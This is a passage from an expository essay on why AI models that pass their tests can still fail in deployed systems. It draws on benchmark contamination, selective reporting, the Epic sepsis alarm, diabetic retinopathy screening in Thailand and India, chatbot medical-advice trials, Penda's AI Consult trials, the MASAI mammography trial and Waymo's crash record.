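The hash of a test set shows which file the testers used, but not whether the labels are right, where the recordings came from, or whether the model trained on them. An enclave will sign a high score from a properly run test even if the network earned it by memorising the test images.

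Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote new questions to match a popular public test and gave both sets to many models. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions, although many leading models showed little difference. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public questions tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised them.

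The usual remedy is to hold back the test data. An authority could record approaches at airports that the detector's maker has never visited and keep the recordings to itself. But with a hosted model, the tester must send the questions to the provider, who could store and train on them. Attestable Audits avoids this by decrypting the questions only inside the enclave. The order of steps in Liang and colleagues' protocol also helps, but it prevents only tuning done after the commitment. If the auditor picks texts from a public collection, the model may already have been trained on them.

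### Results that nobody reports

A signed record of one test contains no information about other tests. A maker that tested 20 versions could publish a genuine record of the one that passed by luck.

Medicine has unusually good evidence on selective reporting, because companies that seek approval for a drug in the United States have to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 registered trials with the published literature. The agency judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive, so even a doctor who read every published paper carefully would have been misled.

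AI developers can do something similar with public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Testing many versions is a normal part of development, but publishing only the best score biases the result upward. If 27 equally good models take a test with independent errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true level.

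Reporting only an overall score can hide bad results too. South and colleagues point out that a facial recognition system's overall accuracy may conceal that it performs much better on white and male faces. Publishing every output would let outsiders find such differences, but competitors could use the outputs to train a copy. Revealing only the score protects the developer's model but prevents this checking. As a compromise, the developer can prove separate scores for groups or conditions that the auditor chooses.

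A pre-registered test plan makes selective reporting easier to detect. Before testing, the maker deposits a dated document that states the model's hash, the data, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the scores it will report. Readers can then see whether a promised result is missing. However, if the maker has its own copy of the test data, it can test versions privately until one passes, and the plan will not show those trials.

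Combining held-back data with a public log closes this gap. If the test can run only in an enclave that the auditor has approved, the log can list every attempt. It should record the start of each run as well as its score, because otherwise whoever controls the machine could keep a bad result out of the log.

### An attested score of 93%

Suppose the maker of the sign detector registers a plan, an authority supplies images that nobody at the company has seen, and an enclave in a neutral data centre runs the only test. The signed record shows that the network found the sign in 93% of images, above the pass mark of 90%. The airline hashes the files in its aircraft, and the hashes match those in the record.

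The airline now has good reason to believe the score, but the score is based on images, and the component's limit applies to signs. If the missed 7% consists of every image of the same few signs, the component misses 350 times as many signs as its limit allows, even though the enclave signed the score correctly. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness", and South and colleagues call a verified evaluation "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

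## Why can a model pass its tests and the system still fail?

American hospitals were in much the same position as the airline with an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The alarm did well in its developer's tests, but those tests measured something slightly different from what a hospital needs.

### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

Epic Systems, which sells software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

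*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

The difference comes largely from how Epic defined a case. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to identify sepsis cases and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already acted. The Michigan researchers discarded alerts that came after the clinician's intervention, since a warning is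 of little use by then. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined onset differently. This is generous to Epic, but it shows that a measure can mislead even when it is calculated correctly.

Even a valid AUC would not show how many patients the alarm helps. An alert could have made a difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 of them, and staff would have had to check about 38 alerted patients to find each one. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold would also increase the share of sepsis cases the model misses, which was already 67%.

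Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did slightly worse than chance in at least one test.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the problems with its definitions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems and found that its measured performance depended heavily on whether they counted patients or individual scores. At Michigan, they chose a threshold at which the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis at some point before its onset. Of all the patients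 it flagged, 13% developed sepsis. When they counted each score separately, only 25% of the scores from the last four hours before sepsis were above the threshold, and only 2% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. The typical Michigan patient had 93 scores, so the model had many chances to flag each patient. The per-patient count is useful to a hospital that wants a watchlist, but a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside immediately needs the four-hour figures.

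The new test still has part of the old problem. A patient counts as a sepsis case only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised does not count as a miss.

### Photographs from a busy clinic

Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, but it had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. A Google system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could return a result within ten minutes.

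For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed the system to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse believed the picture showed no disease.

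Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but it makes the accuracy figure look better because rejected images aren't counted. If a system rejects 20% of images and is right about 90% of the rest, a clinic that monitors only accuracy will see 90%, even though only 72% of patients get a correct answer that day.

The quickest remedy was to change the procedure rather than the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

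The model later performed well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. Rejected images remained a problem, however. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images in the Thai multisite study.

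The system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients, with one image each. The system recognised 97.0% of the severe cases but rejected 20.9% of the images, against 13.1% for human graders. It therefore rejected at least 351 images that specialists could read. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. The 97.0% figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because it covers only readable images and the sample left out images on which the three graders could not reach a consensus.

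The Indian programme also did better than its model in one respect. The model graded four severe cases as moderate, but all four patients still got a referral because the clinics refer moderate cases too. A well-designed procedure can make up for a model's errors, just as the sign detector's confirming step can make up for a few missed images.

### Equipment and software around the model

Some of the Thai delays came from slow internet connections rather than image quality. The system had to upload each picture to remote servers, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours. A laboratory test of the model would not have revealed these delays, but testing the system against a requirement on total response time, over a connection typical of the clinics, could have.

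The second sepsis model depends on a blood test in a similar way. During a patient's first hour in hospital, it can't produce a reliable score without a complete blood count. Depending on the health system, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, the 60% detection rate applies only to the other 70% of cases, so the model detected about 42% of all cases. No model could have given much warning of sepsis that was present almost on arrival, but the AUC doesn't show that a hospital using the alarm to catch sepsis needs another way to find these patients.

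Software that acts on a model's output can make a driving accident worse. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Its collision detection software classified the impact as coming from the side, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian forward. Pulling over, though sensible after many collisions, was the wrong response to this one. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Testing how well the car detects pedestrians ahead of it would not have revealed this fault, because it concerned what the car did after a collision.

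### What people do with a correct answer

Large language models now score very well on medical exams, and many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chatbots help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

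When given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

The gap was much smaller for choosing what to do, which arguably matters more to a patient. The chatbots alone chose the best course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users chose it in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than its users.

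In conversation, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out important details. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Only seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later, whereas a doctor would have asked about them.

About half of the remaining success was lost when people chose their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some also judged the chatbots' answers by how they sounded, including one participant who explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

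The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly. The researchers then had another language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Developers who relied on simulated patients would have overestimated how well people would do and worked on the wrong scenarios.

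The study has two limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out written scenarios, and someone with a real headache knows more about it and has more reason to be careful. The 94.9% baseline is also rather artificial, because no patient types in a complete and well-organised case description. The second limit is a weakness of testing chatbots on such descriptions, so it supports the study's recommendation to test with real users before deployment.

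Doctors have this problem too. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for radiologists, who read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI by itself. Doctors sometimes have good reasons to overrule a model, but in these studies they apparently could not tell well enough when to do so.

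### Safeguards that rely on each other

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also describes the delayed braking.

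| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian. It classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent and that its permitted braking cannot prevent it. It holds back any planned braking for one second and alerts the operator. |
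| About 1 second | The operator looks up. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer. |

Perception was partly to blame for the crash. The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and failed to predict her path. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. But the system detected her from roughly 100 metres away and tracked her until the crash, so it would have passed a test that counted detections.

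The rest of the failure was in how the system responded. Uber's engineers delayed hard braking because false alarms could otherwise cause dangerous manoeuvres, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. The actual impact was at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour and 1.2 seconds from impact is about 21 metres away. If it immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits at about 10 miles per hour. If it starts braking a second later, it hits at about 37.

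Each of these decisions is defensible if another safeguard works. Delaying the brakes is tolerable if the operator is watching. But 1.2 seconds is less than half the reaction time that Pai allows for a pilot, so the alert could hardly help an operator who was not already looking at the road. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. The Volvo's factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians was designed to switch off during Uber's tests.

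Using Uber's software disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, and the software handed over to the operator when a person had the least time to act. A fault tree that multiplied the failure probabilities of the software, the operator and the brakes would have treated their failures as independent and given a very small number. Because of such dependencies, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues) calls for a separate claim about how a component fits into the wider system.

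### Do better models close the gap?

A fair objection is that most of these cases are old. Epic replaced its first sepsis model, Google's system did well in later studies, and the chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues date from 2024. If weak models caused the failures, the failures should decrease as models improve.

The four health systems changed their sepsis model but kept the same procedure for handling alerts, which makes this an unusually clean test of the idea. The second version did better than the first at every site. The AUC rose from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92, and the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis rose from 7–14% to 13–26%.

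| Health system | AUC of the second version | Stays with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The improvement is real, but most alerts are still false, and the site with the best AUC does not have the most reliable alerts. The reason is that sepsis is rarer there. If s is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, f the share of other patients that it flags, and q the share of patients who have sepsis, then

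share of correct alerts = s·q / (s·q + f·(1 − q)).

MetroHealth's model flags only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% in Oregon. But sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so false alarms still make up a larger share of alerts there than in Oregon. For half of MetroHealth's alerts to be correct, that 4% would have to fall to about 1.1%. A better model could achieve this, but how common sepsis is depends on the hospital's patients.

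A hospital also could not safely copy another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan, where the threshold had to be 14. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. They did not measure whether the second version saves lives, which would take a different kind of study. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 used the second.

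The choice of model affects the quality of a chatbot's answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed four chatbots' replies to 222 questions from patients. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%. A model that gives fewer unsafe answers is clearly better, regardless of how people use its answers.

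It is less clear whether better answers lead to better decisions. Of the three chatbots in the trial, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions when given the full scenario (99.2%) and Command R+ was the worst (90.8%). But in conversations with people, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, although the margins of error overlap. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit.

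Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much greater knowledge in the model would help by itself. People's final answers included only about half of the relevant conditions mentioned in conversation. If a new chatbot mentioned a relevant condition every time and people still used half of its correct suggestions, about 50% of final answers would include one, a large improvement on 34.5% but far below the score of the chatbots alone. To do better, the chatbot would have to ask for missing symptoms and give advice that people can act on. A better model may well do both, but exam questions do not measure these abilities, so developers need to test the model with people.

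The causes therefore respond to model quality to very different degrees.

| Cause of failure | What a better model can improve | What people have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is not the property | Nothing directly, and training towards the wrong measure may make matters worse | The definition of a case and the unit of counting |
| Inputs differ from the test | Tolerance of blur, poor light and unfamiliar patients | Lighting, local thresholds and tests on local data |
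| Surrounding equipment and software | Very little | Internet connections, blood tests and rules for braking or pulling over |
| Users misread, ignore or over-trust the output | Clearer questions, steadier advice and fewer false alarms | Training, workload and the way the product presents its output |
| Components combine badly | How often the other safeguards have to act | Which safeguards depend on each other |

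A better model can also weaken a safeguard. Suppose a test car gets into 100 emergencies a year and an alert operator handles 90 of them. A new model halves the number of emergencies to 50, but the operator now sees so few that they stop watching closely and handle only 25. Tests of the model alone would show an improvement, even though unhandled emergencies rose from ten to 25.

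## What evidence can be gathered about the whole system?

Evidence about a complete system ranges from bench tests, which put nobody at risk, to the record of a fleet in daily service. Tests closer to real use rely less on guesses about how users and surroundings will behave. They also take longer and expose more people to a system that may not be safe.

| Method | What it can show | What it assumes | What it costs |
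|---|---|---|---|
| Integration test | The assembled parts work together | The test includes the loads and sequences of real use | Mostly engineers' time |
| Simulation and scenario test | How the system handles chosen situations, including deadly ones | The simulated world behaves like the real one | Building the simulator and checking it |
| Silent running | What the system would have done with real inputs | Its actions would not have changed what came next | Time, and correct warnings that nobody sees |
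| Limited release | How users and surroundings respond | Early users and places resemble later ones | Risk to a small number of people |
| Randomised trial | Whether the system changes outcomes | The trial's sites and software resemble those in later use | Often years, and thousands of participants |
| Operating record | How often harm occurs in service | The comparison group faces similar conditions | Risk to the public at full scale |

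### Integration tests

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes during a patient's visit. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, the model returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that Penda found by testing the tool inside the record system. If a red alert about an earlier section appeared while a clinician was typing a later one, acknowledging the alert made the model check the half-written section too. The model then flagged that section as incomplete, which produced another red alert. A test of the model alone would have missed this fault, because flagging an incomplete note is reasonable.

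Carmakers do similar work with hardware-in-the-loop tests, which run real equipment, such as a brake controller, while a computer simulates the rest of the car. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, uses these tests for brakes and steering (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*).

Integration tests take little effort, but they reveal only problems that the test conditions can trigger. Penda's tests missed a serious delay in the model's answers that occurred when many clinicians used the tool at once. Staff discovered the delay by watching clinicians at work after the release, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. A test with a realistic number of simultaneous users would probably have found the problem earlier.

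### Simulation and its checks

Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test on the road. Webb and colleagues describe three uses: testing chosen scenarios, replaying recorded drives with new software, and examining what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. In the last, called counterfactual simulation, the simulator continues the drive from the moment the human intervened.

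Replays become unreliable once the new software drives differently from the original car. If it brakes earlier in a simple replay, the car behind follows its recorded path and runs into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Engineers can replace the recorded car with a simulated one that reacts, but then the result depends on their model of the other driver.

Engineers can check a simulator against reality in several ways. They can perform the same manoeuvre on a test track and in simulation and compare the stopping distances. They can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and see whether the unchanged software behaves as it did on the road. They can also use the simulator to predict how often the car will brake hard over the next million miles, then compare the prediction with what happens.

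The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the scenario. If it predicts that a car will stop in 20 metres and the real car needs 21, the error doesn't matter when the obstacle is 30 metres away, but when it is 20.5 metres away, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits it. A match between simulated and real driving on ordinary trips is therefore weak evidence that simulated near-misses are accurate, and engineers have few real crashes to compare with simulated ones.

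### The reference driver

Some simulated collisions are unavoidable, so a collision alone does not show that the software drove badly. Waymo therefore compares its software with a model of a human driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. It puts both in the same situation and compares how often and how severely each one crashes. The modelled driver's reaction time starts when something surprises the driver, according to TechYes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance*. NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone.

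In another respect it can be too lenient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs out 15 metres ahead of a car and every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | 12 m/s (27 mph) | 1 second | 22.3 metres | Hits the child at about 10 m/s |
| Software | 12 m/s (27 mph) | 0.3 seconds | 13.9 metres | Stops in time |
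| Driver who slowed down beforehand | 8 m/s (18 mph) | 1 second | 12.6 metres | Stops in time |

When a Waymo is compared with a reference driver from the moment a child appears, the software does better because it reacts faster. This comparison leaves out any caution before that moment. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* relates that Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, raised this objection about a Waymo that hit a child. He argued that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared. If the child had been 13 metres away, the software would have hit the child, but the driver who had slowed down would not have.

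Waymo has since developed a "Reference Driver" with researchers at TU Delft, according to Blogshop's *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans*. It is meant to represent how a careful driver behaves before a crash as well as during it, which would address Koopman's objection if the model is realistic.

### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, a system receives real inputs and records its outputs, but nobody sees or acts on them. This tests the system on real cases without letting it cause harm. Penda used shadow mode to see which alerts clinicians without AI Consult would have received.

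In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many serious ones unresolved as clinicians who could not, so the tool was having little effect. Penda's staff judged the alerts to be good and concluded that clinicians were not noticing or acting on them.

Silent running cannot predict how people will change their behavior once they see the model's output. In one study, the model's first check found a serious problem in 45% to 50% of visits in the silent group throughout. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they learned to avoid common mistakes. A forecast from silent running would have overestimated the number of alerts.

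Silent trials can also raise an ethical problem, because the longer a useful system runs silently, the more patients miss its benefits. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in the silent group. The model had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see, and reviewers thought that following them might have prevented the lapse in care. Penda could not have known beforehand that the alerts were reliable, which is the reason for a silent trial.

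### Limited release

A limited release lets the system affect a small number of real cases. In a new area, Waymo first has people drive its cars, then lets the software drive with a trained operator on board, and finally removes the operator. By September 2020, the software had driven more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of them without an operator on board.

A sample of 74,000 miles reveals only frequent problems. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.14 in 74,000 miles. A fleet several times as dangerous as human drivers could easily have no injury crashes over that distance. The release can still show whether passengers can find the car and whether it gets stuck.

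It also matters who reviews the early cases. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In a later trial, independent physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the second version and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The samples are not directly comparable because the later one contained only red alerts, but an outside review is still a sensible precaution before a wider release.

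### MASAI

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use the system or not. With enough participants, the groups are similar in other respects, so a clear difference in outcomes is probably due to the system.

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed two readers and help radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022.

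The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others developed after the screening.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
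| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers would accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI passed narrowly, because the top of that interval was just below the 20% limit.

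Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction that the AI achieved. This claim is too strong, because the interval includes no change and a moderate increase. But the AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A health service short of radiologists has good reason to adopt a method that saves this much work and is unlikely to be much worse.

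The increase in sensitivity looks more impressive than the change in interval cancers. The rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, but that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, only 11 fewer. The next screening might have caught many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Earlier detection could still save lives, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

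The same page quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez on the trial's limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. It also collected no data on race or ethnicity. The results came out almost five years after the first women enrolled. By then, a hospital might well be buying a newer version of the AI system.

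### AI Consult in Kenya

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the second version of AI Consult to an effectively random half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with visits to 49 who did not, nearly 40,000 visits in all. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

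| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Ordering tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Between the two periods, Penda fixed the slow responses and started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore came from the tool and the coaching together, and a clinic that installs only the software should expect a smaller reduction.

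The reductions are also smaller in absolute terms than they may sound. They imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up questions, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size.

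The study's main weakness is that the physicians rated written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where fuller notes are most likely to explain the improvement. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

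Patient outcomes had a larger role in the next trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

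Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result therefore depends on the adjustment. Adjusting is reasonable here because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic provided 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group.

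Physicians again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool, but treatment failures did not clearly fall. One possible reason is that clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. Another is that many primary care patients recover even after a poor decision. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

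Some benefits may be too rare to show up in 9,000 visits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. One such case barely affects a 14-day failure rate, however much it matters to the family. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

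### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The intervals below account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

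| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
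| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's software can do less to prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind than to prevent crashes caused by its own driving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

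The comparison requires several choices about the human benchmark, including how to account for unreported crashes. Police never hear about many human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

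A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison for human drivers is crashed vehicles per mile. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so using crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because it lacks data on when people drive. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people in them who could be injured. This probably explains little of the difference in injuries, since airbags deploy in empty cars too and airbag crashes fell by just as much.

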